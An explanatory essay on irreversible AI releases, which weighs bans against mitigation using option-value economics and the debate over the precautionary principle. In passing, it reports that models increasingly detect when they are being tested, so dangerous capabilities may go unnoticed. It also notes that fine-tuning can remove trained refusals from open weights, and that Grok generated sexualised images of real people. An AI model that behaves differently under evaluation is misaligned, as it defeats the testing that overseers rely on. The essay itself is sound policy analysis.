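# Irreversible AI deployment and the choice between banning and mitigating

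## What can and cannot be undone after an AI system is released

An AI deployment is irreversible to the extent that nobody can later end access to the system or undo the harm it has done. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can switch it off for every user at once, but once a company publishes a model as a downloadable file, anyone who saved a copy can go on running it. Switching a system off can also come too late, as when pictures from an image generator have already spread across the internet. Governments and AI companies have to decide which capabilities to forbid in advance and which to allow with protections, usually before they know what the harm will be. How much weight irreversibility deserves in such decisions is an old question in environmental economics and law, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

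### Models, weights and access

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful outputs, such as answers to questions. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model.

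Fine-tuning means training a finished model on extra data to adapt it to a particular task or change how it behaves. A clinic might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes. Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that the original developer trained in, including refusing dangerous requests.

That habit is one example of a safeguard, a measure to prevent harm from an AI system. Developers also filter a model's inputs and outputs and monitor for signs of misuse. Filters and monitoring usually run on the provider's servers, outside the weights, so a downloaded copy does not include them.

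Deployment means putting an AI system into use, whether by a company's own staff or by the public. Bengio and colleagues use "release" to mean making the model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own products. They describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to models that come with their training data and code and no restrictions on use. What can be undone depends mainly on whether the weights have left the developer's control.

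Hosted models run on their provider's servers. Users send requests through an app or an API, a channel for other software, and receive outputs but never the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists what the host can still do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Open weights are published for anyone to download, run and modify. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer loses all of those powers over it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes such releases as one-directional, meaning that a developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot take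 them back afterwards.

Hosting a model does not guarantee control over it, because thieves could take the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If a provider shuts down a hosted model, any students that other people trained on its outputs remain.

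### Prohibition and mitigation

A prohibition, or bright-line ban, is a rule set in advance that forbids a capability, a use or a release without weighing each instance. Mitigation means allowing the deployment and reducing the harm through safeguards, monitoring, legal liability or later correction. For example, a legislature could prohibit companies from offering tools for undressing people in photographs, or it could mitigate the harm by allowing image editors but requiring companies to filter requests and pay victims when the filters fail.

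Lawyers and economists also distinguish ex ante rules, which apply before harm occurs, from ex post rules, which apply after it. Prohibition in this sense is always ex ante. If a government orders a product off the market after people have begun using it, that is a forced withdrawal, even if it is called a ban. Mitigation can be either. Testing a model before release, or giving access to a small group first, is ex ante mitigation, while lawsuits, recalls and software patches are ex post. A policy that relies mostly on ex post measures depends on someone being able to correct the problem after the harm appears, which is impossible in some AI cases.

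### Withdrawal, repair and what they cost

People who call an AI release irreversible may mean that it cannot be withdrawn or that its harm cannot be repaired. Withdrawal means ending access to a product or model already in use. Repair means undoing harm that has already happened, or compensating for it. One can be possible without the other. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) makes nearly the same distinction, based on the histories of nuclear power in India, France and the United States. Bergen calls a technology reversible if society can both stop its further development and deployment and undo its undesirable outcomes. A country that closes its reactors meets the first condition but still has nuclear waste to deal with.

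Repair may restore what was there before, or it may only make up for the loss. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages on a user's behalf. An agent can delete a public message, but the people who read it may still know what it said. A saved copy can bring back a file that the agent changed, but restoring the old version can erase a colleague's later work. A harm that can be compensated may still be serious, and people live through it before any compensation arrives. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that a loss may be irreparable because the available remedy is not enough, or perhaps because outsiders can never know whether it is enough. That uncertainty makes it difficult for a court to decide how much to award.

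Withdrawal and repair both take time and money, so few cases are simply reversible or irreversible. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a scale based on how long the effects last, how much it costs to revoke them, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, add that a change is always reversible or irreversible for a particular person or group. A farming village whose soil has washed away cannot wait for new soil to form over geological time, but a national government might be able to restore the land. Pols and Romijn regard the point where a community can no longer reverse a harm with its own means as an important threshold. They also argue that harms can compound, because a community that has suffered a lasting financial loss has less to spend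 on reversing the next harm, and damage it could once have undone becomes permanent for it.

With AI, as in other areas, whether a decision can be reversed depends on who wants to reverse it. A provider that retires a hosted model can bring it back the next day, but a user who had come to rely on the model cannot.

### Sunstein's two meanings of irreversibility

The word "irreversible" needs a narrower meaning before it can help anyone make a decision or explain why irreversible harm should matter more than ordinary damage. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Somebody who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Pols and Romijn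 point out that one could also argue that no change is irreversible, since people could in principle undo its effects with enough time, energy and resources.

A permanent change must also be large and for the worse to justify a special principle against it. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, yet nobody wants a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. But if these conditions were enough, irreversibility would just be one of the things that make a harm serious, and it would need no separate treatment.

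Sunstein finds two meanings of irreversibility that do add something. The first comes from economics and concerns lost flexibility. A decision is irreversible when it removes choices that the decision-maker might have wanted later, after learning more. Economists call the value of keeping those choices open option value, and it can be worth paying for. The second comes from environmental ethics and concerns the loss of something unique, such as a species, that has no real substitute. People do not regard such a loss as equal to any sum of money, and on this view, anyone who counts it as one more cost has misunderstood it. Sunstein adds that this does not make a species infinitely valuable, since people trade unlike goods against each other all the time and will give up only so much to save a species or a friendship. A later article, *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010), applies both meanings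 to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

The two meanings apply to different AI cases. A developer that publishes a model's weights has given up flexibility even if nobody ever misuses the model. A person whose intimate images circulate without consent has lost something that damages do not replace, even if the company behind the tool shut it down within the hour and lost no flexibility.

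The two meanings of irreversibility, lost flexibility and uniqueness, also have different implications for decisions. Lost flexibility suggests spending extra on caution, and in principle one can estimate how much, whereas uniqueness offers a way of thinking about the loss but no such estimate. Under either meaning, both options in a decision can bring irreversible losses. Sunstein notes that money spent on cutting greenhouse gas emissions cannot be recovered either, and that replacing fossil fuels may bring more nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. Delaying a useful AI system likewise deprives some people of help when they need it.

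### The Collingridge dilemma

Flexibility is most valuable when knowledge is going to improve, but the power to act on that knowledge often shrinks over the same period. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he says that a technology is easy to control early on, but too little is then known about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

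Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 designers could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, changing the car had become very difficult. Collingridge blamed entrenchment, his term for how other technologies grow up around the first one, so that changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes groups that also gather around a technology, come to have an interest in keeping it, and obstruct later control. There may be a psychological reason as well. In a 1989 environmental case that Sunstein discusses, Judge Stephen Breyer remarked on an instinct not to tear down projects once they are built.

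Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, so he advised making decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the damage is small and cheap to repair. Croy objects that corrigibility itself costs money. In 1908 nobody could have said how much to spend on monitoring air pollution that nobody expected, so he considers advice to make decisions corrigible empty unless one can predict at least roughly how bad the mistakes will be. He argues that effects can be predicted to varying degrees. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars, because people already had long experience with cars.

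That seems right, and it applies to AI, where each new model resembles earlier ones that millions of people have used. But prediction is still difficult. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after release.

AI also changes the timing Collingridge had in mind. Cars took decades to become entrenched, but a developer that releases open weights loses control of each copy as soon as it is downloaded, possibly before anyone has seen any of the model's effects. The provider of a hosted model keeps technical control for as long as it keeps the weights to itself, and any difficulty in changing or withdrawing the model comes from the people and organisations that depend on it.

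### Four ways in which correction becomes hard

The harms that are hard to correct after an AI release fall into four groups, according to what stands in the way.

- Copies of the weights. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep them, whatever DeepSeek or the hosting websites did afterwards. Here withdrawal itself fails.
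- Dependent users. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT chatbot, some of the people who lost it had grown attached to it. The provider can still end access, but doing so causes a harm of its own.
- Institutions built around a system. The US military brought Anthropic's model Claude into its work, and removing a model from such a setting means replacing the procedures, software and habits that staff have built on it. This is Collingridge's entrenchment, and the obstacle is mostly time and expense.
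- Outputs that spread. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people, and restricting the tool did not remove the images already in circulation. Withdrawal is easy in such a case and does nothing for those already harmed, who need repair.

Several of these can apply to the same release. For example, if someone downloads an open-weight image generator, runs it at home and posts the results, the developer cannot recall the copy of the model or the pictures.

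## What it is worth to keep a choice open

In the 1970s economists found a way to measure the value of lost flexibility. The ordinary way to judge a project is to list the possible outcomes, weight the benefits and costs of each by its probability, and go ahead if the total is above zero. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this test favours acting too soon when the project can't be undone and better knowledge is on its way. A wilderness can't be preserved once it has been built on, so preserving it for now keeps both options open. The ordinary test leaves out the value of being able to decide later, because it only compares building now with never building.

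Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), which considers a proposed ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions more often than they should. This holds even for risk-neutral planners, who care only about the average result.

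The value of keeping a choice open depends on learning. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of an OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owners could clear for farming. They know what crops would earn, but not what the forest's genetic information is worth. If they wait, clearing the forest will give them 140 whatever they learn, while keeping it will give them 320 if the information proves valuable and 60 if it proves nearly worthless. Waiting therefore lets them choose the better option in either case. But if they would never find out what the information was worth, they would gain nothing by waiting.

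### A worked example

Suppose a company can release a product that brings society benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. The product has a 0.3 probability of being harmful, in which case it does society harm worth 60 in the second period if people are still using it. Between the two periods, everyone learns whether it is harmful. For simplicity, a benefit in the second period counts as much as one in the first.

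| Choice | First period | Second period if harmless (0.7) | Second period if harmful (0.3) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, no withdrawal possible | 10 | 10 | −50 | 2 |
| Release, full withdrawal possible | 10 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The irreversible release is worth 10 in the first period, plus 7 for the chance that the product is harmless (0.7 × 10), minus 15 for the chance that it is harmful (0.3 × 50). The total of 2 exceeds the 0 from never releasing, so the release passes the ordinary test. But waiting is worth 7, because the company gives up 10 in the first period while society avoids an expected loss of 15.

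Economists use the term "option value" for two different numbers, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the difference. Quasi-option value, which grew out of the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is what learning adds once the decision-maker has already postponed. A company that waited but learned nothing would expect to lose 8 by releasing in the second period, so it would not release and would end up with 0. With learning it gets 7, so the quasi-option value is 7. The other measure, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment, is the amount by which the chance to postpone improves on the best now-or-never choice, which is 7 − 2 = 5. The OECD chapter also calls this second number quasi-option value.

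Confusing the two values can lead to the wrong decision. Traeger shows that acting now is right only if its ordinary expected value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of postponing without learning, which is zero in this example. Suppose the irreversible release were worth 6 instead of 2. Waiting would still be better, at 7, but the Dixit–Pindyck value would be only 1, so a regulator who compared 6 with 1 would wrongly approve the release.

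If the company can withdraw the product completely, release is worth 17, which is 10 more than waiting. The company avoids the harm just as it would by waiting, and society also gets the first period's benefits. If withdrawal removes only a share *w* of use, release is worth 2 + 15*w*, which is more than waiting when *w* is above one third. If complete withdrawal itself does harm *c*, for example to users who depend on the product, release is worth 17 − 0.3*c*, which is more than waiting when *c* is below about 33.

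The share of use that withdrawal must remove depends heavily on the size of the harm, so one third is not a general threshold. If the harm were 600 instead of 60, withdrawal would have to remove more than 94% of use for release to be better than waiting. A developer that can withdraw most copies of a product, but not all, may therefore have enough control for a moderate harm and far too little for a severe one.

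### When waiting teaches nothing

The example assumes that the company learns the truth whether or not anyone uses the product. If only use reveals the harm, a company that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. It would then decide not to release, so waiting is worth 0, the same as never releasing. The irreversible release is still worth 2, so it is now the better choice.

A small trial can do better than either. Suppose the company releases the product at one tenth of full scale, can withdraw it, and learns the truth from the trial. It gains 1 in the first period and an expected 7 in the second, for a total of 8. Even if it could not withdraw the trial, the total would be 6.5, because only a tenth of the harm would follow. This is the economic case for staged release, giving access first to a limited group and widening it depending on what happens.

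*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar choice for a firm deciding whether to adopt AI in its own operations. The firm can deploy fully, run a pilot or wait. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills the firm builds exceeds the pilot's cost, so uncertainty alone does not justify one. In the worked example, if waiting would also reveal the truth, the pilot is better by only 1, so a set-up cost above 1 would make waiting better. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, counts only the adopting firm's profits and leaves out harm to anyone else.

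### When a rival would supply the product anyway

Waiting is also worth less if the harm would happen anyway. Suppose the product is harmful and the company does not supply it in the second period, but a rival supplies a substitute with probability *s*. The substitute gives people the same capability, with the same benefits and harm. Waiting is now worth 7 − 15*s*. The irreversible release is still worth 2, because people would have the harmful product with or without the rival. Waiting is therefore better only if *s* is below one third.

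Substitutes reduce the value of withdrawal in the same way. The value of a release that can be fully withdrawn falls from 17 to 17 − 15*s*. If the rival is certain to step in, that value is 2, the same as for a release that nobody can withdraw.

A company deciding alone has little control over *s*, although its own release may encourage others. A government can lower *s* by banning the product throughout its jurisdiction. The same facts can therefore justify a general ban even when a single company would achieve little by holding back. The strength of the case for a ban depends on whether it binds the suppliers that people would turn to next.

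### Slow adoption and learning through use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply this reasoning to a whole economy adopting a technology such as generative AI. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, each sector already using the new technology has some chance of being unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. They assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability, and that society becomes more confident in the technology the longer it goes without a disaster.

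A planner acting for society would switch a sector to the new technology when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the extra output from switching now. $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and $\alpha$ measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it would then arrive, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket contains a stuck sector's losses, which are the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which damage ($\delta$) exceeds the output of the new one. The discount rate $\rho$ and the growth rates $g_O$ and $g_N$ convert future amounts into present ones. All the delay in the model comes from irreversibility, because if no sector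 could get stuck, $\eta$ and the whole right side would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more.

The delay before full adoption can be very long. Acemoglu and Lensman try a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes, a 50% chance of getting stuck with the new technology, and damage between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year. If the new one grows at 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years, and if it grows at 3.8%, almost 60. Faster progress leads to slower adoption, partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little of them. The figures are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the real values are.

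Private firms would adopt sooner than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use, set separately for each sector, could correct this, with higher rates where sectors are more likely to get stuck with the technology. If the government cannot tailor taxes this way, it can still improve on leaving firms alone by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allowing free adoption elsewhere.

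Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that the slow path in Acemoglu and Lensman's model rests on the assumption that society learns at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. He calls this "lab learning" because researchers could in effect discover the harm without any use in the market. He compares it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm in the first of two periods equals the level of adoption, where 1 means full use.

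If society can reverse adoption, learning by doing favours moving faster. Suppose a technology yields 10 per period and has a 0.4 chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage worth 30 in every period of use. One period of use has an expected value of 10 − 12 = −2. But full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful, and society keeps it only if it is harmless. The second period is therefore worth 6 on average, and adopting is worth −2 + 6 = 4 in total. If society cannot reverse adoption, the effect depends on the planner's initial beliefs. A planner who expected net benefits slows down, while one who was slightly too pessimistic to adopt may allow some use in order to learn. Lab learning never speeds up adoption, and it slows an optimistic planner if adoption is irreversible.

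Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn, but leave the question to later research. Keeping options open has value in both papers, but the papers differ on whether anyone can discover the harm without widespread use.

Learning by doing also makes small trials look less attractive. With a prior probability of harm of 0.3 and use at a share *x* of full scale, Gans's rule for updating beliefs gives the probability of harm after a trial with no bad news:

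$$\frac{0.3(1-x)}{1-0.3x}.$$

After a clean trial at one tenth scale, the probability of harm is still about 28%. In the worked example, a second-period release is worthwhile only if this probability is below one sixth, because the benefit is 10 and the harm 60. The company would therefore stop even after a clean trial, and the trial would be worth only the 1 it brought in, compared with 8 when it revealed the truth for certain. For a clean result to justify full release, the trial would have to cover more than 53% of full use. Real trials may do better, since a company can monitor a small group closely or choose users who are likely to run into the problem, but the value of a staged release still depends on how well it can expose the particular harm in question.

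Some harms are easier to test for before release than others. Gans notes that testing before sale works well for drugs and building materials, which behave in use much as they did in the test. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond, as with students who lose motivation or a social media algorithm that gradually changes behaviour. Attachment to a chatbot is probably also hard to test for, because it develops over time in ordinary life. Experts can test whether a model helps with a dangerous laboratory procedure without releasing it to the public, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

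A regulator may not know whether people learn about a technology by developing it further or by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both. Further development is risky because it cannot be undone, while waiting delays benefits that people want sooner. The paper proposes an adaptive limit on the pace of development and proves that the limit works even if the regulator does not know how the firm learns. It also judges, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because later models had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. Hindsight is weaker evidence than it may appear, though, because a bad gamble can still turn out well.

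*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development early for safety research with continuing development and pausing later. Stronger models may make later research more productive, and early findings may go out of date as models change. But a late pause leaves the period before it less protected, and may itself be more dangerous because the models are more capable. Learning first is better unless later research is more productive and early findings would have gone out of date.

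In a separate paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) argues that making firms liable for harm after the fact often works better than banning a technology in advance, because firms that may have to pay for harm take that risk into account but can still learn. The model has two competing versions of a technology, either of which might prove harmful, and again assumes that harm appears only through use. Firms can switch between versions in each period at no cost, so the result supports liability for products that people can give up, but offers little guidance on a release that nobody can take back.

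### Harm that comes before anyone can react

In the worked example so far, the harm arrives after everyone has learned the truth. If the harm of 60 arrives in the first period instead, withdrawal comes too late to prevent it. Even a release that can be fully withdrawn is then worth 10 − 18 + 7 = −1, which is less than never releasing.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study this problem for AI agents, including ones that move money. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the views in the paper are their own. In their model, a firm can review an agent's actions, make those actions easier to undo, or prevent a class of actions by making them impossible for the agent. They prove that if an irreversible action is damaging enough, no amount of review or reversibility can substitute for prevention.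 An example of an irreversible action is a payment to an outside account that nobody can recover.

They measure risk by expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1% of the agent's sessions. Without prevention, this cannot fall below

$$\theta \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{0.01}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest loss that counts as catastrophic and $p$ is the chance of such a loss in one session. With a loss of at least $50,000 and a chance of about 0.6%, the floor is roughly $29,700. The firm in their example tolerates only $2,500, so it has to make about 99% of the irreversible class of actions impossible. Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real agents.

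The proof depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This is realistic for an agent that sends payments instantly, but not for one that has to wait for a person to approve each payment. However, Nagaraj and Lee count a separate approval route as prevention, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Their simulation, which drops the assumption, is more persuasive. Its reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions they check, but about 6.6 sessions in every 10,000 end in an irreversible catastrophe, which is around 660 catastrophes a year at a million sessions a year.

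The result supports a narrow ban and does not require giving up agents altogether. For example, a bank could forbid its agents to make irrevocable payments but still let them answer customers or prepare payments for someone else to approve.

### What the models leave out

Economists have rarely measured how much option value matters. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than what the forests were worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement. Neither study shows how large option value would be for AI.

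*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the basic result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later. Someone who badly needs a product today, such as a patient with no other treatment, may be right to take it even though waiting would bring useful information.

The worked example adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it cannot show whether the people who benefit are the people who suffer. It also puts a price on every harm, which is hard to defend for the unique losses Sunstein describes. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a risk-neutral planner and leave out measures to prevent misuse while the technology is in use, which they note could make faster adoption the better choice.

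A more basic difficulty is that nobody may know the probability of harm. If it is *p* in the worked example, the irreversible release is worth 20 − 60*p* and waiting is worth 10 − 10*p*. Release is therefore better than waiting only if *p* is below 0.2, but the ordinary test approves release up to one third. A regulator whose experts give estimates between 0.1 and 0.4 cannot tell which to choose. The OECD chapter points out that waiting may help people estimate the probability itself, which is another reason to delay, but it leaves open whether the method can handle every kind of uncertainty. The precautionary principle, including the versions Sunstein has proposed for irreversible harm, is an attempt to guide decisions in such cases.

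The unknown probability *p* matters much less if the release can be withdrawn. Release with full withdrawal is worth 20 − 10*p*, which is 10 more than waiting at every value of *p*, as long as the harm comes late enough for the company to act and withdrawal costs little. A regulator who can be confident of both conditions does not need to settle the experts' disagreement before allowing the release.

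## The dispute over the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a lack of proof that something is harmful does not excuse failing to guard against the harm. It appeals most to regulators who cannot estimate the probability of harm well enough to do the calculations in the previous section. Critics doubt that it gives these regulators any guidance, and whether they are right depends on which version of the principle they mean.

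### The weak form and the strong form

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage", and under it "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Applegate (2002), in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, considers this the most authoritative wording. He breaks each version of the principle into four elements: the danger that triggers action, the timing of the action relative to the evidence, the response, and reconsideration once people know more.

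Lawyers call the Rio version weak. It removes one excuse for delay but does not oblige a government to do anything in particular, and Applegate notes that it does not specify who has to prove what. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) reports that some critics find weak versions trivial, since nobody seriously demands certainty before taking a precaution.

The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 declared that this burden should fall on "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public". They also dropped Rio's restriction to serious or irreversible damage. The weak form would let a government restrict an AI model on suggestive but incomplete evidence of danger, while the strong form would require the developer to show that the model was safe before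 releasing it.

Applegate argues that critics caricature the principle as a demand for bans, when no text he reviews demands one in absolute terms and governments can choose from a range of responses. He is right about the Rio Declaration. But the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 comes close to requiring at least a temporary ban, because it says that activities "should not proceed" where their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. A burden of proof can also act as a ban if nobody can meet it. A developer can show that a model passed particular tests, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a general-purpose system will never do serious harm.

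### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form but argues that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit of 50 parts per billion might cause more than 100 deaths a year, so precaution seems to require the proposed limit of 10. But the stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending on that scale makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. More expensive water could also lead some households to use private wells, which contain more arsenic. The stricter limit therefore creates health risks too, so the strong form also counts against it.

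The figures in this example are uncertain. The lowest estimate Sunstein cites is one death for every $7 million of regulatory cost, which implies nearly 30 deaths a year from the arsenic rule. The other estimates he cites, $15 million and $50 million per death, imply about 13 and four deaths a year. He does not endorse any of them, and his argument does not depend on exact figures, because if the strong form requires action on any plausible risk, it must also count plausible deaths from regulation.

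Medicines make a more convincing example because restriction harms people more directly. Long testing requirements protect patients from dangerous drugs, but patients who would have benefited from a good drug may die before it reaches the market. Two of the assumptions that the US National Academies list behind cautious risk policy fail for a medicine that people need: that caution has no significant opportunity costs, and that removing a hazard creates no significant new hazards.

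Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* argues that the strong form seems to give direction to many people only because they look at some of the risks and not others. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so a new drug's side effects worry them more than the cures they would miss without it. They also focus on dangers that come easily to mind and neglect how unlikely those dangers are.

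Defenders of the principle reply that governments have biases of their own. Officials may ignore dangers that will only appear after they leave office, and a rule that leans towards caution could correct for this. Sunstein concedes that the reply is plausible in some settings, but he answers that the people harmed by caution may be just as easy to overlook, such as poor people who might benefit from cheaper genetically modified food.

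A second reply comes from the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, whom Applegate discusses. He argues that errors are inevitable under uncertainty and that precaution places their burden on those who profit from the risky activity instead of those it might injure. This works well when a company profits and strangers bear the danger, but badly for medicines, where the people at risk from the product also need it.

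Persson (2016) sets out conditions under which extra precaution is justified, including threats of severe, irreversible and irreplaceable effects, and cases in which missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Conditions like these avoid the paralysis because they do not apply to every risk.

### Two narrower principles

Sunstein (2006) later took a similar route in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposing two principles for cases where he thinks extra caution makes sense.

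Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. This rule is based on option value. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst-case scenarios. Sunstein gives three grounds for it: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and pay off much later, and in some situations nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

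Both principles are hard to apply when the precaution also causes irreversible losses. Suppose a new medicine would save 1,000 lives in its first year, but has a probability *p* of a delayed side effect that would kill 20,000 of that year's patients. A year of either testing or use would reveal whether it has the side effect. Waiting would result in 1,000 deaths and prevent an expected 20,000*p* deaths, so it is better only if *p* is above 5%. Irreversibility does not favor either option, because death from an untreated disease is as permanent as death from a side effect.

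If regulators could not reverse an approval, option value would still favour delay, but the deaths that delay causes would count fully against it. Regulators would then have to weigh those deaths against the option value, which is a form of cost-benefit analysis. The first principle avoids Sunstein's objection only because it is no longer enough by itself to determine whether to delay.

The second principle gives clearer guidance when much more is at stake on one side of the decision than on the other. If the side effect could kill two million people instead of 20,000, waiting is better whenever *p* is above 0.05%. This is still an ordinary expected-value calculation. Sunstein's first two grounds are reasons to do that calculation properly and act on it in time, but not to give a death in a catastrophe more weight than any other death.

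His third ground adds something new, because without *p* there is no calculation to do. A common rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that option is waiting, which at worst leads to 1,000 deaths. But if the medicine treats an epidemic that might kill millions, both options could end in catastrophe, and maximin may not favor either. Maximin also needs a test of which worst cases are plausible, because people can imagine a disaster following from almost anything.

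The objection therefore does not apply to the catastrophic principle when only one option could plausibly lead to catastrophe. This makes the principle useful for far fewer decisions than the strong form was meant to cover.

### How often precaution has been a false alarm

Critics also object on practical grounds that precaution leads governments to restrict things that later turn out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They built on a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

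They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had banned, restricted or labelled an activity because of a suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, they turned first to international scientific bodies, then to national ones, and to journals if neither had reviewed the question.

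| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

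Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. Their review shows that critics often wrongly call regulations false positives, but it is much weaker evidence of how often precaution goes wrong.

One reason is that all 88 cases were published complaints, most of them taken from a handful of works. Nobody counted how many precautionary decisions governments made in total, so the four accusations that held up don't show what share of precautions failed. The sample also probably misses the least visible losses, such as a medicine that no company developed, because people can only complain about losses they notice, like a warning label on a sweetener.

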